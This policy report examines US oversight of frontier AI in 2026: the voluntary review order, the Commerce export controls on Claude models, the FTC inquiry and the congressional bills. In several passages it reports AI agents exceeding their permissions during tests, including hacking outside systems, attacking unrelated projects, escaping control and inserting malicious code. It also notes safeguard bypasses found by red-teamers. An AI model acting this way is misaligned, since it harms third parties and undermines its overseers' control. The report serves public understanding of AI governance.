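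Trump signed a revised order on 2 June, without a ceremony, that cut the period for voluntary review from 90 days to 30. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) quotes Politico describing the change as a victory for the industry. The cut probably matters less than that description suggests. AISI had only four days with GPT-6.2 Astra and still got clear results, so 30 days is long enough to run existing tests. Neither period is long enough to build new ones, since AISI's Zero Energy range took five months. And because the scheme was voluntary, a developer could have refused the longer period.

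The White House played down the order. It said on social media that it was not conducting oversight of AI models (Daily, Halse and colleagues, 2026, *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*).

### Which models the order covers, and who decides

The order applies to "covered frontier models", and the only test for coverage is how good a model is at hacking. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall outside the order. CAISI could still test that model under its own agreement with the developer, because CAISI's remit includes biological and chemical dangers.

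According to the text on the White House website, the order gave officials 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process", meaning a standard set of secret tests, and to determine the score at which a model counts as covered. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects electronic intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks, makes the final decision. It is not entirely clear from the wording whether the director only sets the threshold or also rules on each model. The director must consult several other officials but does not need their agreement.

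| Body | Its part in the review |
|---|---|
| NSA | Helps to develop the tests and the framework; its director makes the decision on coverage |
| Treasury | Helps to develop the tests and the framework; forms a clearinghouse for software flaws |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian government networks | Helps to develop the tests and the framework; its director advises the NSA's |
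| National cyber director and the president's science adviser | Advise on the whole process, including the decision on coverage |
| NIST, the parent body of CAISI | Advises on the tests and the framework |

The government's specialist AI testing centre therefore has a small part in the government's main scheme for reviewing AI, through its parent. There is a reasonable case for putting the NSA in charge, because it knows more than NIST about how foreign governments break into networks, and much of what it knows is secret. But the NSA also breaks into foreign networks, which gives it an interest in models that are good at hacking, apart from whether they are safe to release.

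The Treasury is a more surprising choice. Banks are an obvious target for hackers, which partly explains it. Trust in Bessent may also have helped. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) quotes a source who said that companies and infrastructure operators saw him as "a sober actor".

Keeping the tests secret stops developers from training their models specifically to pass them, and stops attackers from learning which weaknesses worry the NSA. But the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) points out that secrecy may also let officials widen or narrow the scope of the review without telling the public or consulting anyone.

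### What developers give, and what officials may do

A developer that takes part can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", a group of outside organisations that get it early. News reports usually describe this as 30 days before release, without specifying that the release is to these partners. Public release may come much later. If the scheme had existed when Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations on 7 April, officials could have had the model from 8 March.

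These partners are central to the order's purpose, which is to let companies running important systems, such as electricity networks, use the new model to find and fix flaws in those systems before criminals can get a model as good. Anthropic had already done something similar with Mythos Preview, but had chosen the organisations itself. Under the order, the developer and the government choose them together. The law firm A&O Shearman's *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* notes that the order gives no criteria for the choice, although early access to the best model on the market could be worth a lot of money.

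Handing over an unreleased model is risky for the developer, because a thief who copied the weights would have the company's most valuable product, possibly without its safeguards. The order therefore requires suitable rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property, how officials may use the model, and leaks or theft by employees, but it leaves the details to the framework. If an agency lost a company's secrets, the company would have to rely on a contract or another law, because the order creates no enforceable rights.

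The order provides for access, the weakest of the three strengths of review. Officials do not have to make a finding on safety and cannot block a release. The only formal decision is whether the order covers the model. The order expressly does not authorise a compulsory licence, which would probably have needed an act of Congress anyway.

The order also leaves agencies' powers under other laws unchanged, and the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict Anthropic's Claude models that summer. Developers can legally refuse a voluntary review, but they will find it less comfortable to do so knowing that the government has other ways to stop them from selling their products.

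### One model's route through the review

Suppose an American developer is training a model that turns out to be unusually good at hacking. The developer plans to give the model to a group of security companies on 1 March 2027 and to the public on 1 May.

In December, the developer asks the government whether the model is covered. It can ask during development, and has good reason to ask early, because the order sets no deadline for an answer. Officials run the secret tests, and the NSA's director decides. The developer may learn little about how its model scored, since officials share their assessments only "as appropriate".

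If the model is not covered, the process ends there. If it is covered, the developer can give officials access from 30 January, 30 days before the security companies get it. The developer could also offer officials a week, or change its mind and offer nothing. During this time, the developer and officials agree on the trusted partners. Officials might suggest adding an electricity company and a firm that supplies software to rural hospitals.

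On 1 March the partners start using the model to search their own software for flaws. The clearinghouse that the Treasury formed under another part of the order is supposed to check the flaws they report and coordinate the repairs, so that ten companies do not waste time on the same flaw. If this goes well, the partners will have fixed the worst flaws by 1 May, when anyone with an account can use the model.

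The two months between March and May are more useful to these companies than the 30 days officials had. But the order does not require such a gap, so a developer worried about a rival could release the model to its partners and the public on the same day.

Suppose that in February officials find the model can take over a well-defended network in a few hours. They can warn the developer, ask it to wait and speed up the repairs. If the developer thinks they are exaggerating, it can still release the model on 1 May without government approval.

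The order's access period also begins too late to catch many incidents that occur during a developer's own testing. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that in early August Meta became the third major AI company to disclose that one of its models had breached another company's systems during such testing. A developer can ask earlier whether its model is covered, but it is not required to ask, or to keep the model off the internet while it waits for a reply.

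The order also does not cover what happens after release. It does not specify whether the developer and the government should repeat the process if the developer improves the model in July and keeps the name, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

### A framework that few people have read

The 60-day deadline passed on 1 August. Two days later a White House official said that the voluntary framework had been ready on time, but would not say what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, and that officials were talking to "many more" companies. White House staff went through the finished version with the industry on 4 August.

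The same day, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the White House did not plan to publish the framework and that only companies taking part in the process would see the details. The order classifies the hacking tests but not the framework, which mostly concerns procedure. An official explained that unclassified status "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

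There is a good argument for keeping the tests secret, but a much weaker one for keeping the procedure secret. Driving examiners do not tell learners the route in advance, but the rules for booking, passing and appealing a test are public. Publishing how developers apply, how long officials take and how they choose trusted partners would not help anyone carry out a cyberattack.

Criticism came from both the left and the right. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump on 9 September to publish the framework. A day later, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* confirmed that he had not. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that usually opposes regulation, objected that outsiders would not learn what criteria would be used to evaluate models, who the trusted partners were or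 even which companies had been invited to take part.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act. In September the government gave it 132 pages of records, but they revealed very little, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). The two sides also agreed that month on producing documents, but the White House's cyber office later declined to hand over the key ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The framework was still unpublished in December 2026.

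This makes it hard to tell which companies have agreed to the review. PBS named Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as participants when Trump signed the order. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Microsoft was among the companies that went over the framework at the August meeting, and that the AI chipmaker Nvidia also sent staff. But attending a meeting is different from promising to hand over a model, and the government has not published a list of companies that have promised to do so.

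The federal government has not named any model that went through the process. Frontier developers released several models with strong hacking abilities between August and December, so officials probably saw at least one of them. The public cannot tell whether they did, how long they had, or whether a developer changed anything as a result.

### CAISI after the order

CAISI might have filled some of this gap, because it runs unclassified tests and used to publish many of the results. But that summer, administration officials told it to pause public reports on its model reviews while they carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, describes a dispute inside the White House over who should review the most powerful models and how much the public should see.

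One case from that summer shows why the pause matters. Mitchell reports in *SCOOP* that when the Commerce Department lifted its export controls on Claude, Anthropic said CAISI's researchers had tested its safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That may well be right, but the public heard the government's opinion from Anthropic and had no CAISI report to compare it with.

By November the centre had "stopped publishing its research", according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. This is slightly too broad, because NIST lists an assessment of GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August, and a draft guide on measuring how much AI helps people do things they could not do alone. Its other 2026 assessments include those of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which are also Chinese and open-weight. Reports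 on these models reveal no American company's secrets, but buyers and voters have less information about the American models that far more of them use.

The centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget, though its list of duties is at least as long. In April the Commerce Department hired Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as the centre's director and dropped him within days. His replacement resigned after about three months, and the head of NIST has also run the centre since then.

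Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that political advisers could soften findings that embarrass the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. Both could happen, and softened findings would be difficult to notice without published results.

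### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

Over the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and AISI disclosed that AI agents had acted against real outside systems during tests. The administration responded in the autumn with two more measures, but neither gave officials a new power to examine models.

On 29 September Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It has four layers of checks, all run by the companies themselves. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that these include internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms for the companies as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A company that breaks its promises faces no penalty under the Accord.

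Under the Accord, companies test their own models, whereas the June order at least lets government staff test them. The one advantage of self-checks is timing, because a company's safety team can stop an experiment within minutes and examine a model long before anyone outside knows it exists. OpenAI, for example, paused some internal work with GPT-6 Astra before the launch. But a safety team reports to people who want to release the product, and a board that overruled the team would not have to tell anyone. By early November, the administration had not explained how it would monitor companies' compliance with the Accord.

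A company can also pass every check in such a scheme and still be wrong about its model. OpenAI's own tests of Astra looked reassuring, but outside testers at AISI designed a different test and found that the model carried out full attacks on an unrelated simulated project in 29.2% of runs. More internal audits would not necessarily have revealed this.

The second measure is a government task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October and which is led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). He has since formally established it, and its charter sets a 120-day deadline, which falls in early 2027. A task force can get rival departments to agree on a policy, which would be useful after the disputes over CAISI. But it does not oblige developers to submit models,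 and they still decide whether to release them.

*As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reports that the task force does not include CISA. This is an odd omission for a government whose main worry is hacking. The June order gave CISA a leading part in designing the review and told it to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities improve their cyber defences. Experts told Geller that the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA. Although intelligence agencies may be better at judging what a model can do to a water company's computers, CISA is better placed to help the company protect them.

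Trump has also asked his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology for a report on the risks.

### Is voluntary review enough?

Supporters of the voluntary approach worry most that, if approval were compulsory, a shortage of testers could delay an American company's model while a Chinese rival released its own. This is a serious concern because CAISI, the government's testing centre, has had staffing troubles and has been unable to keep a director for more than a few months. The government should be careful about giving the same staff the power to block releases across the industry.

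They can also argue that cooperation gives testers better information. A developer that trusts the testers may show them an unfinished model, switch off its safeguards and admit which faults it has not managed to fix, while one that fears a ban has a reason to show them only what the law requires. Britain's experience gives this argument some support, since AISI got this kind of access without any legal powers.

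But AISI's experience also shows a weakness of depending on consent. In September Anthropic twice declined to give it a new model to test. The companies most likely to refuse a review are those that have something to hide, are in a hurry or think the testers are wrong, and an outside check would be most useful in these cases. Supporters of compulsory review in Congress want to remove the option to refuse, and one of their bills would give officials 45 days with a model.

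Secrecy weakens the case for the American version in particular. AISI's results usually appear a few weeks after a model's release, so a company that refuses to take part, or ignores a serious finding, risks embarrassment. In the United States, officials could have warned a developer about a model now on sale without its customers knowing. The Associated Press compares this with car safety testing, in which federal researchers crash cars into walls and publish the results. Carmakers improve their designs partly because buyers can look up the scores.

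Smaller companies have the more practical complaint that reading the framework helps a developer plan its launch. A developer that has read it can estimate whether its next model will be covered, allow a month for the review and prepare a list of partners, while one that has not may find all this out shortly before its launch. Critics quoted by Nolan warn that the government may be quietly deciding who gets a head start. This fear could be exaggerated, because a threshold based on advanced hacking ability may never affect most small developers, but they cannot check because the threshold is classified.

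Developers of open-weight models have even more reason to want the details. Officials discussed such models at the August meeting, but *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. Review before release matters most for these models, because nobody can withdraw weights once they are published. A Chinese developer such as Z.ai is unlikely to volunteer for an NSA review.

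The order could still be worthwhile even if it only lets American hospitals and banks repair their software a month or two before attackers get a comparable model. Open models were four to seven months behind closed ones on AISI's cyber tasks, which leaves time for many repairs. The government would not need the power to block a release, but the best developers would have to take part each time, and trusted partners would need enough staff to fix what the model finds. A rural hospital with two IT workers, for example, may not be able to act on a list of 400 flaws.

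The arrangement may also be short-lived. Transformer points out that CAISSI's main duties are not written into law. The review rests on an executive order, so a future president could end it on the first day in office, as Trump did with Biden's reporting rules.

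## US action under existing law: the Commerce order on Claude and the FTC inquiry

On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump signed the order on voluntary review, the Commerce Department made Anthropic cut off foreign access to two models it had already released. The department used export control law, which it more often applies to goods such as advanced chips. That autumn, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic and OpenAI under consumer protection law. Both US agencies used existing powers, as Ofcom and the ICO did in the Grok case.

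### Eighteen days of export controls

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and went on general sale. Mythos 5 has fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for finding and fixing software flaws.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised concerns with the White House. The Commerce Department then wrote to Anthropic, barring foreign nationals from both models unless the company obtained a licence. The ban also applied inside the United States and covered Anthropic's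 foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no details of the national security concern.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
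| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners. |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department restricts foreign access, and Anthropic switches off both models. |
| 16 June | Bloomberg publishes the department's letter. |
| 23 June | Legion LegalTech, an American customer, sues the government. |
| 26 June | The government lets selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again. |
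| 30 June | The Commerce Department withdraws the restrictions. |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide. |

To get the restrictions lifted, Anthropic trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that the filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

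Anthropic also promised to give the US government earlier access to its most capable new models and their safeguards, assign staff to work with government testers, and report serious weaknesses quickly. Some of this continued existing work. But Anthropic announced the promises on the day the government lifted the restrictions on the company's best products, so they were only loosely voluntary.

According to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". For 18 days, Anthropic had needed a licence to offer Fable 5 to anyone abroad, although the June executive order did not authorise compulsory licences.

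### Is using a chatbot an export?

An American company that wants to sell certain advanced chips to China needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department. The same rules cover technical knowledge, and giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export to that person's home country.

BIS can immediately impose a licence requirement on one company, without making a new rule, by sending it an "is informed" letter. It had previously used such letters to block chip sales to China. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the June order as the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

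Lutnick cited two legal provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. Section 744.22 of the export regulations addresses the risk that foreign military intelligence bodies will use an American product. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that this regulation concerns a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, while the letter covered foreigners from every country, including the UK.

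A bigger legal doubt is whether Anthropic exports anything when a customer abroad uses its model. The customer gets answers over the internet but does not see the weights or code. BIS has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules, and has said that having potential access to technology does not count as receiving it.

The government could reply that a foreign company can ask a model huge numbers of questions and train a rival on the answers, a process called distillation that Anthropic itself has warned about. This argument looks weak because software buyers can also sometimes work out a program's source code from the version that runs on their computers, yet export law does not treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The government has a better case when it comes to Anthropic's foreign employees who work directly with the weights.

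Law professor Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, finds the order's legal basis plausible, partly because some of a model's answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might themselves count as controlled technology. That reasoning would more easily justify blocking those answers than banning every foreign user. He also notes that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access. House members evidently doubted that existing law already covered it.

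No court resolved whether the order exceeded the 2018 Act. Legion LegalTech argued that it did, but dropped its case after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented the company.

### What users outside the United States lost

The letter reached Anthropic at 10.21pm British time on a Friday, and within hours British users had lost both models. The immediate damage was probably limited, because few products could have depended on models that were three days old, and companies could switch to Opus 4.8. A similar order against a model that had been on sale for a year would do much more damage, especially to the makers of certified medical tools built on it.

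In *What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain*, Key (2026) warns that frequent orders of this kind would put British companies that build on American models at a disadvantage. Downing Street asked for an exemption. A source told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*. The refusal may help explain why British ministers later gave such priority to keeping access to American systems.

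The European Union also lost access to Mythos, within days of Anthropic offering it in early June after weeks of negotiation. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, learned that it would not get the access it expected. The order named only the two new models, so some companies kept access to an older one. The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* reports that Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos could still use Mythos Preview.

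The order also made no exception for AISI, which had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before launch and whose staff were among the people best qualified to find further faults in them. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that shutting out foreign safety institutes weakens the evidence governments would need in a shared crisis.

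AISI was testing Mythos 5 by late July, but its access came under pressure again in September. The White House wanted American officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before AISI did, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). This may explain why AISI did not get some new models that month. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites a report that the administration dropped the request in October. AISI therefore depends on the US government's goodwill as well as the developers'.

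### The government's defence and the objections

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, defended the order as a last resort. He said that a partner trusted by both sides had shown that Fable 5's safeguards could fail in a dangerous way, and that Anthropic refused when the administration asked it to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* quotes a similar account that an official gave Axios.

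Anthropic replied that the software flaws in the Amazon report were minor and that weaker models could find them too. The report contained one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. When Anthropic later tested eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, all of them reproduced the demonstration. Although Anthropic ran these tests itself, they are good evidence that the report did not reveal a new danger.

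They do not show that the safeguards would have held against a more determined attacker. On 9 June, the head of AISI's red team, which tries to break safeguards, said the team had made "substantial progress" towards a general way around Fable 5's protections, The Stack reported. That would have been a stronger reason for concern than the report that prompted the order. Even so, the attack was incomplete and came from government experts, so it did not show that a criminal could use the model to break into a bank.

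Many of the objections came from cybersecurity professionals. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* reports that more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions. They had a practical reason to object, because the order took a tool away from people who were using it to repair software. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, added that all software has flaws that need fixing, so finding one cannot by itself justify a shutdown.

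Others suspected a political motive. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk earlier in the year, and the two were in court over it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models. But Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports that the White House asked OpenAI later that month to delay the wide release of GPT-5.6. That makes a vendetta against Anthropic a less convincing explanation, though OpenAI, unlike Anthropic, did not receive a legal order. Sacks, who had defended the order against Anthropic, was by then warning against restricting access to American models.

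European politicians worried that Washington could switch off their technology at any time. Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* that this is the wrong lesson, because the order may have reflected a real security concern and was not a deliberate move against allies. Whatever the motive, a British company that lost access to the model would want to know how to avoid losing access to the next one.

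The Commerce Department had published no standard that a model's safeguards had to meet, and the restrictions would last until BIS sent another letter. Anthropic could apply for licences, but this was hardly practical for a product with so many foreign users. The 2018 Act exempts most decisions made under it from the usual rules for challenging federal agencies in court. A customer could still argue, as Legion did, that the department had exceeded its powers, but a judge might take months to decide.

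A developer could not protect itself by cooperating beforehand either. Officials had tested Fable 5 before launch, but they had no formal power to approve it, and passing their tests gave Anthropic no assurance about how the government would treat the model three days after its release. CEPA, a think tank that works on US-European relations, objected that the government had disabled a model it had reviewed and cleared, though "cleared" overstates what the tests did.

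Anthropic did not object to giving the government the power to stop a release. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for such a power days earlier, with protection against arbitrary decisions. The company wanted Congress to set out a fair and open process based on technical evidence. The strongest argument for the Commerce Department's approach is speed, because a formal hearing could have left a dangerous model on sale for weeks. A law could also allow quick action by letting officials suspend a model at once and requiring them to justify the decision soon afterwards.

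### The FTC's inquiry into Anthropic and OpenAI

The FTC has moved much more slowly. On 30 September, Walker (2026) reported in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* that the agency was investigating the two companies, amid scrutiny of security incidents they had not previously disclosed. An FTC spokesperson soon confirmed the investigation to CBS News and said it also covered other AI companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026).

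On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, which are similar to subpoenas. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that each ran to more than 50 pages. The agency wanted documents on security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, as well as marketing materials. It also planned to question executives and send demands to other AI organisations. OpenAI said it would "engage constructively", according to *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026).

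The request for marketing materials makes sense given the general ban on unfair and deceptive practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause them substantial harm that they cannot reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh. If a company advertised tight control over its agents while its own records showed that they repeatedly escaped, the FTC could argue that it had deceived its customers.

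The incidents themselves are harder to fit into consumer law. When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face during a test, the victim was another technology company, and the public could not yet buy the models involved. The FTC might argue that such incidents also put ordinary people's data at risk, but it would need evidence. A deception case would be simpler, but the FTC could bring one only against a company that had made misleading claims or left out something important. A developer could reduce its risk of facing such a case by promising less, without making its models any safer.

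Companies have more protection against the FTC than Anthropic had against the Commerce Department, because the FTC cannot take a model off the market just by sending a letter. Companies can ask the agency to narrow or withdraw a demand, and if they refuse to comply, the FTC has to go to court to enforce it. Unless a company settles, the FTC must prove that it broke the law before an administrative judge or a federal court.

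The FTC's political position is less reassuring because its chair, Andrew Ferguson, also co-chairs the Super Intelligence Force, the task force Trump announced in October. That month the task force responded to Anthropic's unauthorised use of government systems by telling all AI companies to report and fix incidents immediately. Ferguson therefore helps run the president's AI policy while leading an agency that is supposed to judge the same companies on the evidence.

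Later in October, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the agency had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. By early December, the FTC had not publicly accused either company of breaking the law, and it has no fixed deadline for deciding whether to do so.

The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first breach of the general ban, so a settlement could matter more if it finds a violation. Its privacy and data security settlements often require a company to have outside experts assess its practices every two years for 20 years. A similar settlement with Anthropic or OpenAI could require regular outside checks of that company without a new law, but it would not bind competitors.

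## Bills in Congress that would make review compulsory

Congress would have to pass a law to make every frontier developer submit its models for review. The findings of an earlier Senate bill cite a September 2023 hearing where senators were told that the government might lack the authority to respond to extreme national security risks from frontier models.

By December 2026, members of Congress had proposed at least seven plans for regulating frontier models, none of which had passed. Some would have government staff test a model before release, and others would rely on private auditors. Two would let the government block a model or shut it down.

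### Warner's AI Safety Board

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat and vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, wants to create an AI Safety Board. His Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026 would give officials access to a frontier model at least 45 days before release. Developers would also have to report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours in some cases.

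The June executive order gives officials up to 30 days with a model, but only if the developer agrees. Making review compulsory would be a bigger change than extending it by two weeks.

A compulsory review could also start later than a voluntary one, depending on what counts as release. Suppose again that a developer plans to give its model to a group of security companies on 1 March 2027 and to the public on 1 May. Under the voluntary order, officials could have the model from 30 January. If the 45 days run back from the public launch, officials get it by 17 March. If they run back from the day the security companies get it, officials have it by 15 January.

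Warner had introduced another bill in July, the Secure A.I. Development Act, which would give the NSA access to a model at least 21 days before it goes on the market. Developers would have to hand over the weights and the software needed to run them, a bigger demand than letting officials query a model that stays on the developer's computers. The NSA could run the model on its own secret networks and test it against weaknesses it would not want a company to know about. But it would also hold copies of the best American models, which would give foreign spies one more place to steal them from.

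Compulsory access would not by itself keep a dangerous model off the market. *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, the law firm King & Spalding's analysis of the July bill, points out that release does not depend on the NSA completing its tests. A developer that delivered its weights on time could release the model on schedule even if the NSA had just seen it take over a well-defended network. The bill also does not specify what happens if the 21 days run out before the tests are finished, or how to resolve a disagreement about the results.

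A developer that failed to comply would face a fine of at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed available, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). Over a year, the minimum would be $36.5 million, or about 7% of revenue for a company with $500 million in annual revenue. It would be a much smaller share for the largest developers, some of which might accept the fine to launch ahead of a rival.

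The two bills also treat incidents differently. The Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026) described the July bill's reporting system as voluntary, while the September bill sets deadlines. The July bill's definition of a safety incident is usefully broad. The text published by the U.S. Senate (2026) covers any event that materially increases the risk of an AI system endangering life, health, property or the environment, so nobody has to be hurt for an event to count. The agent's attempt to slip malicious code into a public software project during AISI's July test would probably qualify, even though the project's maintainer refused the code.

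### Cruz's objection

On 29 September, Warner asked the Senate to pass the AI Safety Board bill by unanimous consent, a quick procedure that fails if any senator objects. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*). The Senate never voted on the bill, so the result does not show how many other senators opposed it.

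Warner bases his case for a law partly on how the administration acted without one. In August, he and four other Democratic senators complained about its "haphazard" responses to models from Anthropic and OpenAI and its opaque standards for judging national security risk, according to *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). By then the Commerce Department had restricted Claude for 18 days without publishing a standard that Anthropic could have met in advance.

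Cruz was negotiating a rival bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, but the talks had stalled by the day he blocked Warner's bill. "We don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill," he told Everett and Gold (2026) in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. Cruz said he was frustrated that any markup, the committee session where members amend and vote on a bill, would have to wait until after the November election.

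He also wants federal rules to replace what he calls a chaotic patchwork of state laws, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Passing Warner's bill first would probably have weakened his position, because Democrats would already have had compulsory testing and so less reason to accept limits on the states in exchange for it.

### How the plans differ

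| Plan | Who would review models | When | What the reviewer could do | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Senate, 2025) | Energy Department | Before release | Demand information and test; no release without the developer's cooperation | Introduced, not passed |
| Great American AI Act (House draft, June 2026) | Private auditors licensed by CAISI | At recurring audits | Look for serious safety incidents | Frontier rules moved into the FRONTIER Act |
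| FRONTIER Act (House, July 2026) | Independent auditors | At recurring audits | Assess the developer | Introduced, not passed |
| Secure A.I. Development Act (Senate, July 2026) | NSA | At least 21 days before release | Test | Introduced, not passed |
| "Kill switch" bill (House, July 2026) | Federal government | When a model appears risky | Restrict it or shut it down | Not passed |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act (Senate, September 2026) | AI Safety Board | At least 45 days before release | Examine the model | Blocked on 29 September |
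| Senate negotiators' draft (September 2026) | In dispute | Before release | Support a government decision to block | No published text |

The plans also use different tests for which models to cover. The 2025 Senate bill applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. This test is easy to apply because a developer knows roughly how much computing power it will use before training starts, but it becomes a poor guide to danger if developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing power. The Senate negotiators would cover models with the most advanced capabilities. That is closer to what worries people, but someone has to test a model before anyone knows whether the law applies to it.

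House members have had no more success than senators in getting a bill passed. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by mid-September. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses. Sponsors can reintroduce the same text, but it has to go back through committee.

### The Energy Department's right to test

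Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025, months before Claude Mythos Preview changed the administration's attitude to testing. The bill would require developers to take part in an Energy Department testing programme and, on request, hand over information that could include training data and model weights. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a campaign group, welcomed the bill as "a serious attempt" at transparency and accountability.

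The Energy Department is a reasonable choice of reviewer because it runs the American nuclear weapons laboratories. Its scientists already work with secrets and can judge whether a model's advice on weapons is correct. They have less experience persuading software companies to change their products.

A developer that released a model without taking part would face a fine of at least $1 million a day, ten times the minimum in Warner's July bill. The ban on release applies to developers that refuse to cooperate, so one that supplied everything the department asked for could release its model even if the results were alarming. The bill therefore makes access a condition of release, which is stronger than the executive order but weaker than requiring approval. It would not override state laws, and it would require the department to use what it learns to propose a permanent system to Congress.

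Hawley and Blumenthal were still pressing congressional leaders for a vote a year later, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

### Private auditors in the House bills

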